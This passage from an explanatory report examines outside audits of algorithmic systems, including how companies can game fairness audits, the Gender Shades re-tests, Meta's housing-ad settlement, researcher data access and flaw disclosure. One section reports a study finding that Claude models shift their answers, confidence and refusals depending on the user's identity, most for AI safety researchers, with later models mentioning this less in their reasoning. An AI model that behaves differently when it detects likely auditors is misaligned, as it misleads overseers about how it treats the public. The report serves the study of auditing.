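Asking more questions doesn't help an auditor if they all go through an interface that the company runs for auditors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that the auditor can't detect manipulated answers if those answers meet the fairness threshold. The company can answer every question using a substitute system that meets the threshold.

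Checking a company's answers against reference data also fails if the company knows which data the auditor will use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that the company can then always pick answers that look both fair and honest, as long as some fair set of answers is plausible. Public benchmarks are therefore a poor defence against a company that is willing to cheat.

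If a company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, an auditor can't use its answers to some questions to predict its answers to the rest. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that no strategy for choosing questions can then beat random sampling. Their experiments suggest that the high-capacity models companies commonly use are particularly hard to audit for this reason.

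An auditor can still make cheating riskier by using information that the company doesn't control or can't see. If the auditor has private reference data, the company can hide only so much unfairness before its answers look wrong. An imperfect second source also works. The 2023 paper simulates a company that shows auditors a fairer model than the one its users get. The auditor compares the official interface with the public website, guessing applicants' gender from their first names with about 94% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor detects the deception 70% of the time.

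The comparison works only if the company does not recognise the auditor on the public site and does not supply the figures the auditor uses to judge how accurate the name-guessing is. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company supplies those figures, it can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

In a 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues try to hide the auditor's questions from the company. The company answers a large pool of, say, 2,000 applications and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with a cryptographic method that hides which ones were chosen. The auditor also plants a few applications whose true outcomes are already known, for example from the public website, and can detect cheating if the company changes its answer to any of these.

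Suppose the lender needs to hide 10 points and the auditor has planted five applications, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the lender. In an ordinary audit, the lender changes 20 of 400 answers and gets caught about 18% of the time. With hidden questions, 310 changes among the 2,000 answers are enough to pass 95% of the time, according to the paper's formula. Making all 310 would get the lender caught about 48% of the time. But the proof doesn't show that the lender needs all 310, so it might be able to cheat with less risk. The method also works less well when one group is small. In a test on hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8% of the pool, detection remained unlikely even with 50 planted items.

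Most of this work concerns yes-or-no decisions and simulated cheating, so it doesn't show how common real cheating is. A mismatch between two sources doesn't prove bad faith. For example, errors in a dataset that Facebook gave to outside researchers undermined published work, but Imana and colleagues describe them as inadvertent.

### Answers that depend on who asks

Auditors can get unrepresentative answers from a company even when it isn't cheating. AI models can sometimes identify the person they are talking to. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this changes how the models behave.

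The team ran Anthropic's Claude models inside Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. They invented 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: ordinary Americans, famous people in AI, unknown people with the same employers as the famous ones, and celebrities from other fields. Every profile got the same set of about 100 items on each task. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers written by an AI, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

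On average, Claude behaved only slightly differently with famous AI people than with ordinary users. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often for both groups.

The shifts were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, which is far outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely to when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. AI safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 profiles but eight of the ten with the largest overall shifts.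 The team also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. The models' reported confidence in their own behaviour was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

These figures probably overstate the effect for a typical task, because the team expanded only the tasks that showed a signal in a pilot and used models with some of the largest effects. Several more clear-cut tasks showed no effect. The study also measured answers to fixed prompts, not long pieces of real work.

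The people most likely to audit a model are also the ones it treats most unusually. A well-known safety researcher who tests borderline requests from a work account may measure a slightly different product from the one the public uses. Testing under invented names avoids this problem but, as Zhong and colleagues stress, would miss anything a model does only for particular real people. It would be sensible for auditors to test under both real and invented names.

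### How long a finding lasts

An accurate audit result can become outdated when the company updates the system. If a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, a small update can invalidate an audit that found no problems. The company may even change the system during an audit. Godinot and colleagues report in a 2026 paper that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation on the platform.

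The sample sizes above apply to one version of a system. An auditor who wants to rule out a 0.1% fault in a product with monthly updates needs 2,995 new tests each month, or about 36,000 a year, unless there is good reason to think that an update did not change the relevant part. Outside-the-box access helps because the company's change records can show which tests are worth repeating.

An auditor re-testing a system needs to ask new questions. Repeating the original ones catches some accidental changes, but it doesn't catch a company that switches models on purpose. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that a company can pass an audit and then install a different model that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked. If that model is flexible enough, it can behave quite differently everywhere else.

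Detection methods can also stop working on newer models. In the Transluce study, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning, so an auditor could often spot the influence by reading it. The newest Claude models tested did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted with the user's identity.

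## Do companies fix what uninvited audits expose?

Sometimes they do. The best-documented case is an audit of facial analysis software. In the spring of 2017, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru tested three services that guess whether a photographed face belongs to a man or a woman. The sellers were Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The auditors used the services as any software developer could, without any agreement with the companies.

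### Gender Shades and the re-test

The usual test photographs would have hidden the problem, since about 80% of the people in one common benchmark and 86% in another had lighter skin. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries with contrasting skin tones and many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale.

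Overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. But the services misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but more than 60% of the errors. Poor photographs don't seem to explain the gap, because the South African portraits were consistent in quality and all of Microsoft's errors on them were on darker-skinned women.

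The auditors borrowed their disclosure procedure from computer security. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies, with the company names removed. IBM replied the same day, according to AI News. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper, with the companies named, at a conference on 24 February. She also presented results for a new version that IBM had just produced.

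For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions: IBM 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. The re-test added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

| Service | Error, darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error, all faces, August 2018 |
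|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7% to 30.4%. These figures are percentage points, which make the companies' improvements look more alike than they were. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points, or about half, while Microsoft's fell by 19.3 points, or more than nine-tenths.

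### Would the companies have improved anyway?

Amazon and Kairos did worse than all three named companies in August 2018, with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%. This difference doesn't show that the audit had an effect, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have improved a lot since then or not at all, so their progress can't be compared with that of the named companies.

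The figures still limit how much Amazon and Kairos could have improved. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22.5 points at the three named companies. To have improved as much, Amazon would have had to start at 53.8%, which is worse than chance, and Kairos at 45.0%. If neither had a higher error rate in 2017 than IBM, the worst of the named companies, Amazon improved by at most 3.3 points and Kairos by at most 12.2. The named companies' average improvement would then be at least 19 points larger than Amazon's and 10 points larger than Kairos's.

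The named companies probably improved faster, but the audit may not be the reason. Five companies are too few to average out other differences between them, and Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the comparison companies at random. They picked Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit. If the audit's publicity also pushed Kairos to improve, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

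IBM's speed is a reason to doubt that the audit prompted all of its changes. When the audit came out, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system told MIT News that IBM already had a new model, with a different neural network and a balanced set of half a million images. IBM had received the paper only about two months earlier, a short time to collect the images, train the network and release the product. Some of the work had probably begun before anyone at IBM read the paper.

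IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced new versions of their facial-analysis systems, which suggests that the audit had some influence. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women and hardly at all for lighter-skinned men, but this is weaker evidence of the audit's influence than it looks, because the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero.

Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be the one that hadn't reacted. Megvii released its update a day after Microsoft, which fits this account, although Megvii must have started work on it earlier. Most plausibly, the audit led the companies to give a solvable problem higher priority. AI News quotes Buolamwini's own explanation that "they made it a priority".

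Not every company reacted well to this kind of research. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that she had met "corporate hostility" after publishing evidence of bias in an AI product.

### How much did the fix cover?

The re-test measured one task on one set of photographs. The companies did not have the photographs, but the paper described them well enough for anyone to assemble a similar set, and IBM did. IBM then reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside re-test found 16.97%. A customer who read only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved. The rates differed mainly because IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence.

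Guessing gender is also one of the less dangerous uses of facial analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on checking whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, they produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can get someone arrested, and making a system better at guessing gender doesn't prevent false matches.

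IBM's effort to diversify its training data also caused a new problem, because it built a dataset from photographs on the sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. In June 2020, during mass protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These changes went much further than reducing error rates. Campaigners and politicians had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, but nobody can separate its contribution from that of the protests.

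### Re-tests of other products

The results look less encouraging for a related technology, image-tagging services, which attach words such as "woman", "smile" or "sweater" to a photograph. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues ran the same 597 portraits through these services in October 2018 and August 2021. The people in the portraits wore identical grey T-shirts and neutral expressions, and had reported their own race and gender.

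Google had announced in early 2020 that it would stop labelling people by gender, and the re-test confirmed that it had. Clarifai, a smaller company, used mostly female tags for 41% of the women in 2018 and 58% in 2021, with almost no loss of accuracy for men. But it also used an emotion tag on 91% of the portraits, up from 76%, although nobody in them was showing emotion.

Amazon's service got better at identifying men's gender and worse at identifying women's. The share of men given mostly male tags rose from 23% in 2018 to 82% in 2021, while the share of women given mostly female tags fell from 87% to 43%. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from about 56% to 62%, so anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the service had improved. Amazon's and Clarifai's services were both less likely to identify gender correctly for Black people than for Asian people, the reference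 group.

Microsoft's results are the most revealing because its face service had done so well in the Gender Shades re-test. Two months later, its separate image-tagging service gave mostly female tags to only 4% of the women. Nearly three years later the figure was 6%. The company evidently knew how to tell men from women in photographs, but it had not extended that improvement to a product that Gender Shades did not test.

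Barlas and colleagues note that repeating a test can't explain why results changed. They could not retest the IBM service from their 2018 test because it was closing down and no longer accepted new users. They also cite a repeat of a well-known audit that compared the share of women in Google image results for various occupations with US employment statistics. Little had improved between 2015 and 2020.

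Airbnb, the home rental platform, made several changes after an audit, but they only partly addressed what it found. In 2015 the economists Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests to about 6,400 hosts in five US cities from invented guests who differed only in name. Hosts accepted 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from guests with distinctively African American names. Guests then described similar experiences on social media, and at least one sued. Airbnb commissioned a review in 2016, and in 2018 it stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they had accepted the booking.

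But the experiment had varied names, and hosts could still see those. In Oregon, Airbnb later agreed to show only initials until the host accepts, as part of a settlement with customers who had sued. Airbnb has also reported that in 2021, guests who appeared to be Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests who appeared to be white. This 2.7-point gap isn't comparable to the 8-point gap in the experiment, because Airbnb measured real guests, many of whom had good reviews, while the experiment used new accounts with none.

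YouTube had publicly promised to recommend less misinformation. For *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), Matúš Tomlein and colleagues had automated accounts watch videos that promoted conspiracy theories, then recorded what YouTube recommended. They compared the results with an audit from the previous year and found little improvement. The comparison shows that the promises had not yet made much difference to what such a viewer would see, though it can't isolate the algorithm's effect because the supply of videos also changes from year to year.

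### Facebook's housing advertisements

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, changed its ad delivery system only after years of research and a lawsuit. An advertiser picks an eligible audience, and the company's software then decides which of those people see the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, showed that this delivery step can skew an ad's audience by race and gender even if the advertiser tries to include everyone. The ad's content and budget both affected the skew, as did Facebook's predictions of who would find the ad relevant.

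The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had already charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, shortly before the paper came out. That same month, Facebook settled a separate case with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and agreed to change the tools advertisers use to choose an audience. A later outside audit found that the redesigned tools still produced demographically biased audiences.

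The housing department's case went to the Justice Department, which sued Meta and settled in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. The more important terms required Meta to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads and to build a new delivery system under court supervision.

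Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. While a housing ad is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people who could have. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together. For each ad, the settlement measures the remaining gap like this:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

An "impression" is one showing of an ad to one person. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Under targets the Justice Department announced in January 2023, Meta had until the end of that year to bring the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of larger housing ads, and the variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81.0% of them.

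Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the numbers as an outside reviewer. According to its report, Meta proposed it for the role and the Justice Department consented. Meta also pays Guidehouse. In July 2023, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had confirmed compliance. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024.

These reports can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but do little to verify the underlying data. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta sends the reviewer aggregated data every four months, and the reviewer recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. The reviewer runs no test ads and has limited means of checking Meta's counts. It also receives no information about costs.

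### What an independent test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The ads were actually for things like university courses, golf and a hair product, because Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the label. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

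The team ran 18 pairs to study race. The variance was above 10% in every pair without the system, but with it the variance was always below 10%, and below 5% in 15 pairs. Gender mattered less in this test, because the variance was already under 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

This is good evidence that the system has an effect, but the test can't fully confirm that it hits the right target, because outsiders don't know the eligible shares that Meta uses. Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had the system switched on, then judged the same ads against that average. If the system steered every ad towards the wrong mix of people, this method would not reveal it.

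The effect on job and credit ads was much weaker. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to both, although the settlement covers only housing. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad with each label and with none. With no label, 60% to 65% of its impressions went to Black users. With the housing label, the share was 43% to 44%, close to the estimated target of 42%. With the job or credit label, it was 55% to 60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing.

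This is the closest the Facebook case comes to a controlled comparison between a legal duty and a voluntary promise. The company, the ad and the name of the system were the same, but the large improvement appeared only where a court could enforce it. However, the comparison used only one unusual ad with three audiences, and Meta has not published its targets for jobs and credit. A test with real job ads might give a different result.

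Even for housing, the improvement had drawbacks. Across the 36 pairs, ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less. This is a strange result for a measure meant to widen access to housing, and it is avoidable, since Imana and colleagues got better results by dividing an ad's budget between groups.

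The settlement's own measure allows some of this. It counts impressions rather than people, so an ad that a hundred men see once and one woman sees a hundred times counts as balanced. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received about 79% of all impressions. Meta could in principle leave the largest 19% of housing ads uncorrected and still meet its target for race. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta does this, but the reviewer's reports would not show it if it did.

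Both research and legal pressure seem to have contributed to the changes at Facebook. The housing department brought its charge before the most important paper appeared, so that paper can't have started the case. But journalists, civil rights auditors and academics had been collecting evidence for years, and their work helped to shift attention from advertisers' choices to the delivery system. Without the lawsuit, Meta might never have built the new system, and the weak results for jobs and credit suggest that any system it did build would have been less effective. The researchers then identified the fix's drawbacks for the people it was supposed to help, which neither the court nor the reviewer had done.

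### What the fixed cases have in common

In the clearest successes, the audit reduced the problem to a single number or a yes-or-no question, such as the error rate for darker-skinned women or whether a service uses gender tags. The companies could also make the change without losing much money. A more accurate face service is easier to sell, gender tags were a minor feature for Google, and advertisers seem to bear much of the cost of Meta's new system. A competitor, the press or a court also kept up the pressure after publication.

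Companies tended to fix only what the auditors or the court had specified. Microsoft improved its face service but not its image tags, and Meta's system worked well for housing but poorly for jobs. Instacart ended tests of item prices but let retailers and brands keep testing promotions. An auditor who wants a broad improvement should probably test several related products from the start.

These shared features can't reliably predict whether a company will fix a problem, because they come from a few cases with known outcomes. The audit of Google's image search also produced numbers that anyone could understand, but little had changed five years later.

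Published re-tests are also a selected sample, because re-testing takes work and researchers have more reason to do it when a company has announced a fix. Suppose 20 of 100 audits lead to a fix, and researchers write up half of the fixes but only a tenth of the failures. The published record would then contain ten successes and eight failures, which gives a success rate of 56% instead of 20%. The real proportions are unknown. Discontinued products also drop out of the record, as IBM's image tagger did.

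The bias can also run the other way. Campaign groups have a good reason to report that a platform has failed a second test, as Global Witness did with TikTok, because a broken promise makes a stronger story than a kept one. EU law now requires audits of every large platform on a fixed schedule, which at least removes the choice of whom to test and when.

Independent auditors can reduce the problem themselves by setting a date for the re-test before they know how the company will respond, and by measuring a few companies they don't intend to name. If Buolamwini and Gebru had also run their 1,270 portraits through Amazon's and Kairos's software in 2017, there would now be a before-and-after comparison for all five companies.

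## Do voluntary access and flaw-reporting programmes work?

Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need permission to test three face services, but outsiders need the company's agreement to rearrange thousands of people's Facebook feeds and then survey them about politics, or to read the code that ranks posts on X. Companies have agreed to both, and have also shared data and paid people to report faults. Researchers learned a lot this way, but examples of products that improved as a result are much harder to find, and the companies have since closed several of these channels.

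### Facebook's data for academics

In 2018 Facebook promised to share data with academics who studied misinformation, through a new organisation called Social Science One. The promise came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and was partly meant to restore trust. More than a year and a half after the promise, Social Science One's leaders wrote in their *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* that Facebook had "still not provided academics with anything approaching adequate data access".

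The full dataset eventually held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, according to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. Researchers could see how often people of different ages, countries and political leanings had viewed, clicked or shared each link. Facebook included only links with at least 100 public shares.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect, about half of its US users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that academics had been using the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error when the dataset didn't match information Facebook had just published about its top posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes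 for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

In at least one study, the error affected the results less than researchers had feared. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. They had been studying the effect of the 100-share minimum, which fake news is more likely than other content to reach because the people who see it are more likely to share it publicly. Data from the measurement company Nielsen suggested that fake news received 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018. The figure was 10% in the faulty dataset and 7% in the corrected one. The 100-share minimum, which Facebook had openly disclosed, therefore distorted the result more than the error did. The error also made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that it wasn't deliberate.

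Both discoveries depended on a second source of data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend using one to catch companies that cheat, and it evidently reveals honest errors too.

The dataset was better suited to measuring misinformation than to reducing it. A summary of past clicks can show how far a false story travelled, but not which part of the ranking software to change. Facebook also controlled how long the data stayed useful. As of September 2024, it had not updated the dataset since 2022, according to Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

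### The 2020 election experiments

Meta gave a group of US academics much deeper access during the 2020 presidential election. Its researchers worked with them to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, then surveyed those users about politics.

One experiment replaced the usual ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that people then spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Another experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reported that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Neither experiment had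 much detectable effect on political attitudes.

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta wrote that the academics in its 2020 US election research partnership had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project, watching 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not consider it a model for other projects. Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

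The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on research design and interpretation. But Meta paid for the studies, kept the raw data and could veto work on privacy or legal grounds. It also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The feed experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the order doesn't prove that Meta was protecting its image.

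In another, equally ambiguous incident, the academics asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data after all. Former employees had warned Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

Under its terms, the project could do little to improve Facebook. Some academics wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta didn't allow it. Meta's executives also couldn't see the results until a few weeks before publication, more than two and a half years after the election, because of a rule that protected the studies from interference. Wagner thought the delay made major changes before the 2024 election less likely.

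Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the first four papers as further evidence that the platforms' key features alone don't cause harmful polarisation. According to Wagner and *Science*, Clegg's statement went beyond the findings. Wagner added that an election campaign is probably the hardest time to reduce polarisation.

Another problem with the feed experiment, which its published results did not mention, is that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ordinary ranked feed during the experiment. The changes were intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. They also altered what the experiment was measuring, because the comparison group was the people who kept the ordinary feed. Using Social Science One's dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views during a period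 that began on 3 November 2020.

Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. The emergency period covered at most 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes caused the whole 24% drop on those days, the gap without them would have been roughly 32%. So the finding probably holds despite the critique, but with a smaller gap. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election rumours may also have affected the estimate.

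Outsiders still don't know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. The academics had registered their research plans in advance, but platforms have no similar practice for changes to their algorithms. The emergency changes may be the most useful part of the episode for improving Facebook, because they seem to have reduced exposure to untrustworthy news. Meta then reversed them, and Bagchi and colleagues cite employees' claims that it did so for the sake of growth.

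### Free tools that companies withdrew

An application programming interface (API) lets a researcher's software request data directly from a platform. Twitter had long offered a free one, and from 2021 an academic programme let researchers collect up to 10 million posts a month. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, on subjects from the spread of information to public health. Even Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022 and later renamed it X, had cited Botometer, a university tool that used the API to detect automated accounts.

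In February 2023, under Musk, Twitter announced that it would end free access. A $100 monthly plan now provided 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the old academic allowance, and large organisations paid $42,000 a month. Botometer stopped working. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reports a survey of 167 affected researchers, who had cancelled, halted or redirected more than 100 projects. About half were increasingly worried about legal trouble, since X had just sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had documented hate speech on the platform. Because the survey covered affected researchers, it doesn't measure what share of all Twitter research stopped.

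Murtfeldt and colleagues found that the number of Twitter studies had grown by a median of 25% a year until 2023, then fell by 13%. If that growth had continued for one more year, there would have been about 40% more studies than there were. Growth might have slowed anyway, but many 2024 studies probably relied on data collected before the closure, so the full loss may take longer to appear.

Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API in July 2023, at about $12,000 a year for a typical research project. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) links these restrictions to the platforms' adoption of AI because each came within about six months of a new AI product or feature. This timing is weak evidence of a motive, because platforms launch AI features so often that many restrictions would fall within six months of one by chance. X's AI assistant, Grok, also came out in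 November 2023, months after X ended free access.

Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that had embarrassed it. CrowdTangle let journalists as well as academics see which public posts were getting the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose used it to run an automated Twitter account that listed the top link posts from US Facebook pages each day. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. Meta's Nick Clegg defended the closure by pointing out that CrowdTangle couldn't measure how many people saw a post. That criticism is fair, and CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include views.

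But the Library excludes most news organisations. Academics who want to query it with their own software need approval from an ethics board and signatures from their institution, and some waited a month or more for an answer. More than 170 people and organisations signed a letter asking Meta to keep CrowdTangle open until January 2025. Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election (Meta's notice *CrowdTangle*, 2024). Meta did respond to feedback from early testers of the Library by making some of the improvements they had discussed with its developers, including a way to analyse comments. These changes improved the research tool, but not Facebook itself.

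### What X's published code shows

In 2023 X published much of the code for its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in a user's feed. Musk promised that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how much the code reveals by auditing the version that X released in September 2025.

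The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, so they started with the finished feed rather than reading the code from beginning to end. They traced each decision back to the code, data or model that produced it, as far as the published files allowed. They also checked whether the current system could reach each piece of code, because X had left old code in place. Without this check, they would have mistaken 36 missing settings in abandoned code for gaps in the live system.

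They sorted the components into four classes according to how much an outsider can see.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and the values it uses | The rule that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The logic, but not the values X uses in practice | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III | A request to an outside service and the type of answer | Grok's labels for spam and violence |
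| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

Suppose X is deciding whether to show someone a reply from an account they don't follow. The code removes the reply if it is more than 48 hours old. A model then estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like or a repost, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Nobody outside X can calculate this score, because X has not released the model and sets the real weights elsewhere. Every weight in the published code is zero, so that version would give every post a total of zero. Finally, the code by default multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score.

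The code did help Bekavac and Mayer establish some facts about paid "verification". The 2023 version multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies these boosts, but its ranking model still receives the verification status of a post's author, with unknown effect. The code also allows Grok to label the political leaning of posts. According to a comment beside the label, it doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing else in the release contradicts this. X could still log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives.

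Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depends on something X has not published, including the ranking models, the instructions Grok receives and the definitions of labels such as "low quality". Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but X has made only two substantive updates to the public version since its first release. In January 2026, X separately published a rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

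The clearest change between releases is that X removed the boosts for paying users, but researchers can't tell from the code whether outside criticism contributed. The audit's main practical result is a list of missing items that researchers could now request by name. X's voluntary programme doesn't oblige it to supply them, and X could stop publishing code altogether.

### Reporting faults

Some companies invite outsiders to report particular faults. The custom in computer security of giving a company time for repairs before going public is called coordinated disclosure, and usually works like this:

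1. The company publishes rules about which systems people may test and what they must avoid, such as looking at other users' data.
2. Someone finds a fault and promptly sends the company a private report.
3. The company confirms the fault and works on a repair. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, may handle communication between them.
4. The finder keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and may then publish them.

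In a bounty, the company also sets prizes and decides which reports qualify for them.

Companies should repair faults faster if they expect the public to find out. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this with records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded faster to faults that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better communication with them. These results suggest that both publicity and a good formal channel can speed up repairs.

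The disclosed faults were not chosen at random, however, so these estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between the faults. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the team's figures for 2001 to 2003 and suggested that the raw pattern does not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 publicly exploited faults and found that publishing working attack code before a patch existed did not make companies release fixes any faster and gave criminals a head start, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, because someone can announce that a fault exists without showing how to exploit it. A private report with a firm deadline seems a reasonable compromise,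 since it keeps some of the pressure on the company without immediately helping attackers.

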